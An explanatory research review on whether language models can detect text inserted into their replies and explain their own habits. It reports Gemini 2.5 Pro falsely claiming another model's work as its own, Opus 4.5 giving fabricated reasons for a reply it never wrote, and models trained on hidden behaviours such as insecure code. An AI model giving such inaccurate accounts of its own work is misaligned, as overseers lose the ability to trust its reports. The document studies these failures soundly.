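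Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted opinion without reporting an insertion in 12% of trials with a prefilled answer, 25% with altered reasoning and 28% with a false earlier reply. In one conversation, the researchers prefilled an opening that praised city weekends. The model continued the praise for a paragraph, then described the countryside and finally chose it. When asked later, it did not identify the opening as inserted. In another 28% of the trials with a prefilled answer, the model followed the inserted opinion but later reported the insertion.

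### What gives an insertion away

When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged altered reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible tag around the reasoning. The 95% detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects untagged text. For prefilled answers, it cited a mismatch with its usual voice in 77% of cases and claims it would not make, such as having tasted a food, in 57%. These are the model's own explanations, but results from varying the inserted text also suggest that it relies on style.

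Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversing the preference multiplied the odds for Opus 4.5 by only 1.7. For Gemini 3 Flash, reversing the preference multiplied the odds by 3.7, while rephrasing had no measurable effect. Some models missed even extreme changes. Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of insertions in pirate dialect, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076.

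In longer conversations, some apparent recognition came from traces unrelated to authorship. The testing software had left hidden tags in messages written by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the messages were not its own. On one set of chat logs, Opus 4.5's measured attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. Success at the task also biased the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed successful programming work by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

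The researchers also gave 14 models the same conversations, some with a replaced assistant turn, and asked them to estimate the probability of tampering. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling altered turns from original ones, but it was poor at identifying which sentences were foreign. Several models that were worse at detection did better at this. So even when a model correctly reports that its reply contains foreign text, the opening may not be the foreign part. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies, so a chatbot's silence about its opening is no evidence that the chatbot wrote it.

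### Whether a model can describe its own habits

With a learned habit, there is no inserted text to detect, so the model would need information about its own training. Some experiments suggest that models can have such information. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could describe behaviours they had learned from examples alone. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats three of these experiments on downloadable models.

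In one experiment, researchers trained a Gemma model to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, without ever describing this preference to it. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model gave answers that matched its training 100% of the time. A Qwen model that had learned to write insecure code described its code accurately in 85% of answers. A model trained to get people to say a secret word identified the word 66% or 56% of the time, depending on the word.

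These reports may not require the model to examine its behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's internal values. If those numbers represent something like "risky", they could make the model both choose gambles and describe itself as a risk-taker. The sets for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common, so the ability to describe one habit may not carry over to another. A model can easily have a concept of risk, but it is less clear that it has one for its own tendency to write "Certainly".

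Training can also improve a model's predictions about itself. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it more accurately than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, the model also adjusted its predictions. A commercial chatbot without this training may do worse.

Another, simpler explanation to rule out is that the model is describing a pattern visible in the conversation. If the last ten replies all open with "Certainly", the model receives them as part of its input and can detect the repetition. Lindsey doesn't count a description as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its earlier output. Asking in a new conversation removes the earlier replies, though the model's answer may still draw on training data about how chatbots tend to write.

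### Why the stated reason may be wrong

A model that correctly describes its habit may still be unable to identify where the habit came from. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation after the answer, in a separate computation. That computation may construct a plausible reason from the answer alone, without using whatever caused the answer. Transcripts can't show whether this happened, because an explanation could omit the real cause even if the computation used it.

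In the *Prefill Awareness* experiment, researchers gave Opus 4.5 a false earlier reply that preferred an open-plan workspace. Asked for a final choice, the model picked a private nook and explained, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." The model had not written that answer, so its explanation could not be true. On more serious questions about ethics and AI behaviour, Opus 4.5 resisted far more of the insertions but almost never said that it had not written them. Instead, it criticised the question or described the inserted text as its own mistake.

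Models seem inclined to blame themselves in other settings too. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models misjudged which text a teenager had written and explained their errors after learning the truth. They blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state changed with the wording around a task, even when the underlying state did not.

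*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That is too strong as a general claim, because the model's answer in Lindsey's "bread" experiment changed with its earlier internal state. There is also evidence that explanations carry useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often.

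These successes are about which parts of a question affect a model's answer. They don't show that a model can tell whether a behaviour comes from training or from a hidden instruction. If a chatbot says it opens with "Certainly" because it wants to be helpful, that explanation may help people predict how its next reply will open and still be wrong about the cause.

A chatbot may instead attribute the opening of its reply to its system prompt and quote the line supposedly responsible. Like any leaked prompt, that line may be invented, and *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) notes that models can write convincing prompts. *Just Ask* (2026) could check one recited prompt, from Grok 4.1 Fast, against the version xAI had published, and found a similarity of 0.89. Even a match that close wouldn't confirm that an individual line about openings was genuine.

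### Short openings in the model's usual style

None of these experiments inserted a short opening that the model often writes anyway. Lindsey forced random words, the Llama prefills changed the topic, and the prefilled answers for Opus 4.5 were at least 15 words long. In the closest case, the prefilled answers imitated the model's own style, and detection dropped to zero.

Other models probably can't do much better, because the text after a prefilled "Certainly" normally has the same probabilities as if the model had chosen the word, as with the prefilled brace. The same is true of the model's answer when a user asks who wrote the word, so the model can judge only how likely the word was.

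Suppose software prefills "Certainly" in half of all replies, and the model opens the others with that word with probability p. If a reply opens with "Certainly", the chance that the word was prefilled is 1 / (1 + p). The table shows the estimate of an ideal detector that knows p exactly.

| Probability of "Certainly" without a prefill | Surprise | Chance that the word was a prefill |
|---|---|---|
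| 97% | 0.03 | 51% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 67% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 99.5% |

When a habit is strong, a model with perfect self-knowledge can move its estimate only from 50% to 51%. A more capable model can't do better, because the information it would need is not in its input. Users mostly ask about openings that sound typical of the chatbot, and these are likely to be in the top row.

With open weights, a tester can sometimes detect an insertion without the model's testimony by measuring surprise (S) and entropy (H) on a local copy. This works for "Haggis is" because those words disrupt the model's plan, but "Certainly, here" leaves the topic open. If "Certainly" has a probability of 97% and all other openings count as one alternative, H is about 0.13 and S about 0.03, so (S − H) / H is about −0.8. The formula then predicts that the model becomes more certain after the word, whether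 the word was inserted or the model chose it. At a probability of 5%, the ratio would be about +14 and the insertion should stand out.

The tester can see this difference without the entropy of later text, because she can read the probability of "Certainly" from the local copy. If a service opens every reply with a word to which the local copy assigns a probability of only 5%, this suggests that the service is adding something, which could be either a prefill or a hidden instruction. If the probability is 97%, a habit is enough to explain the replies, but the service could still be prefilling the word.
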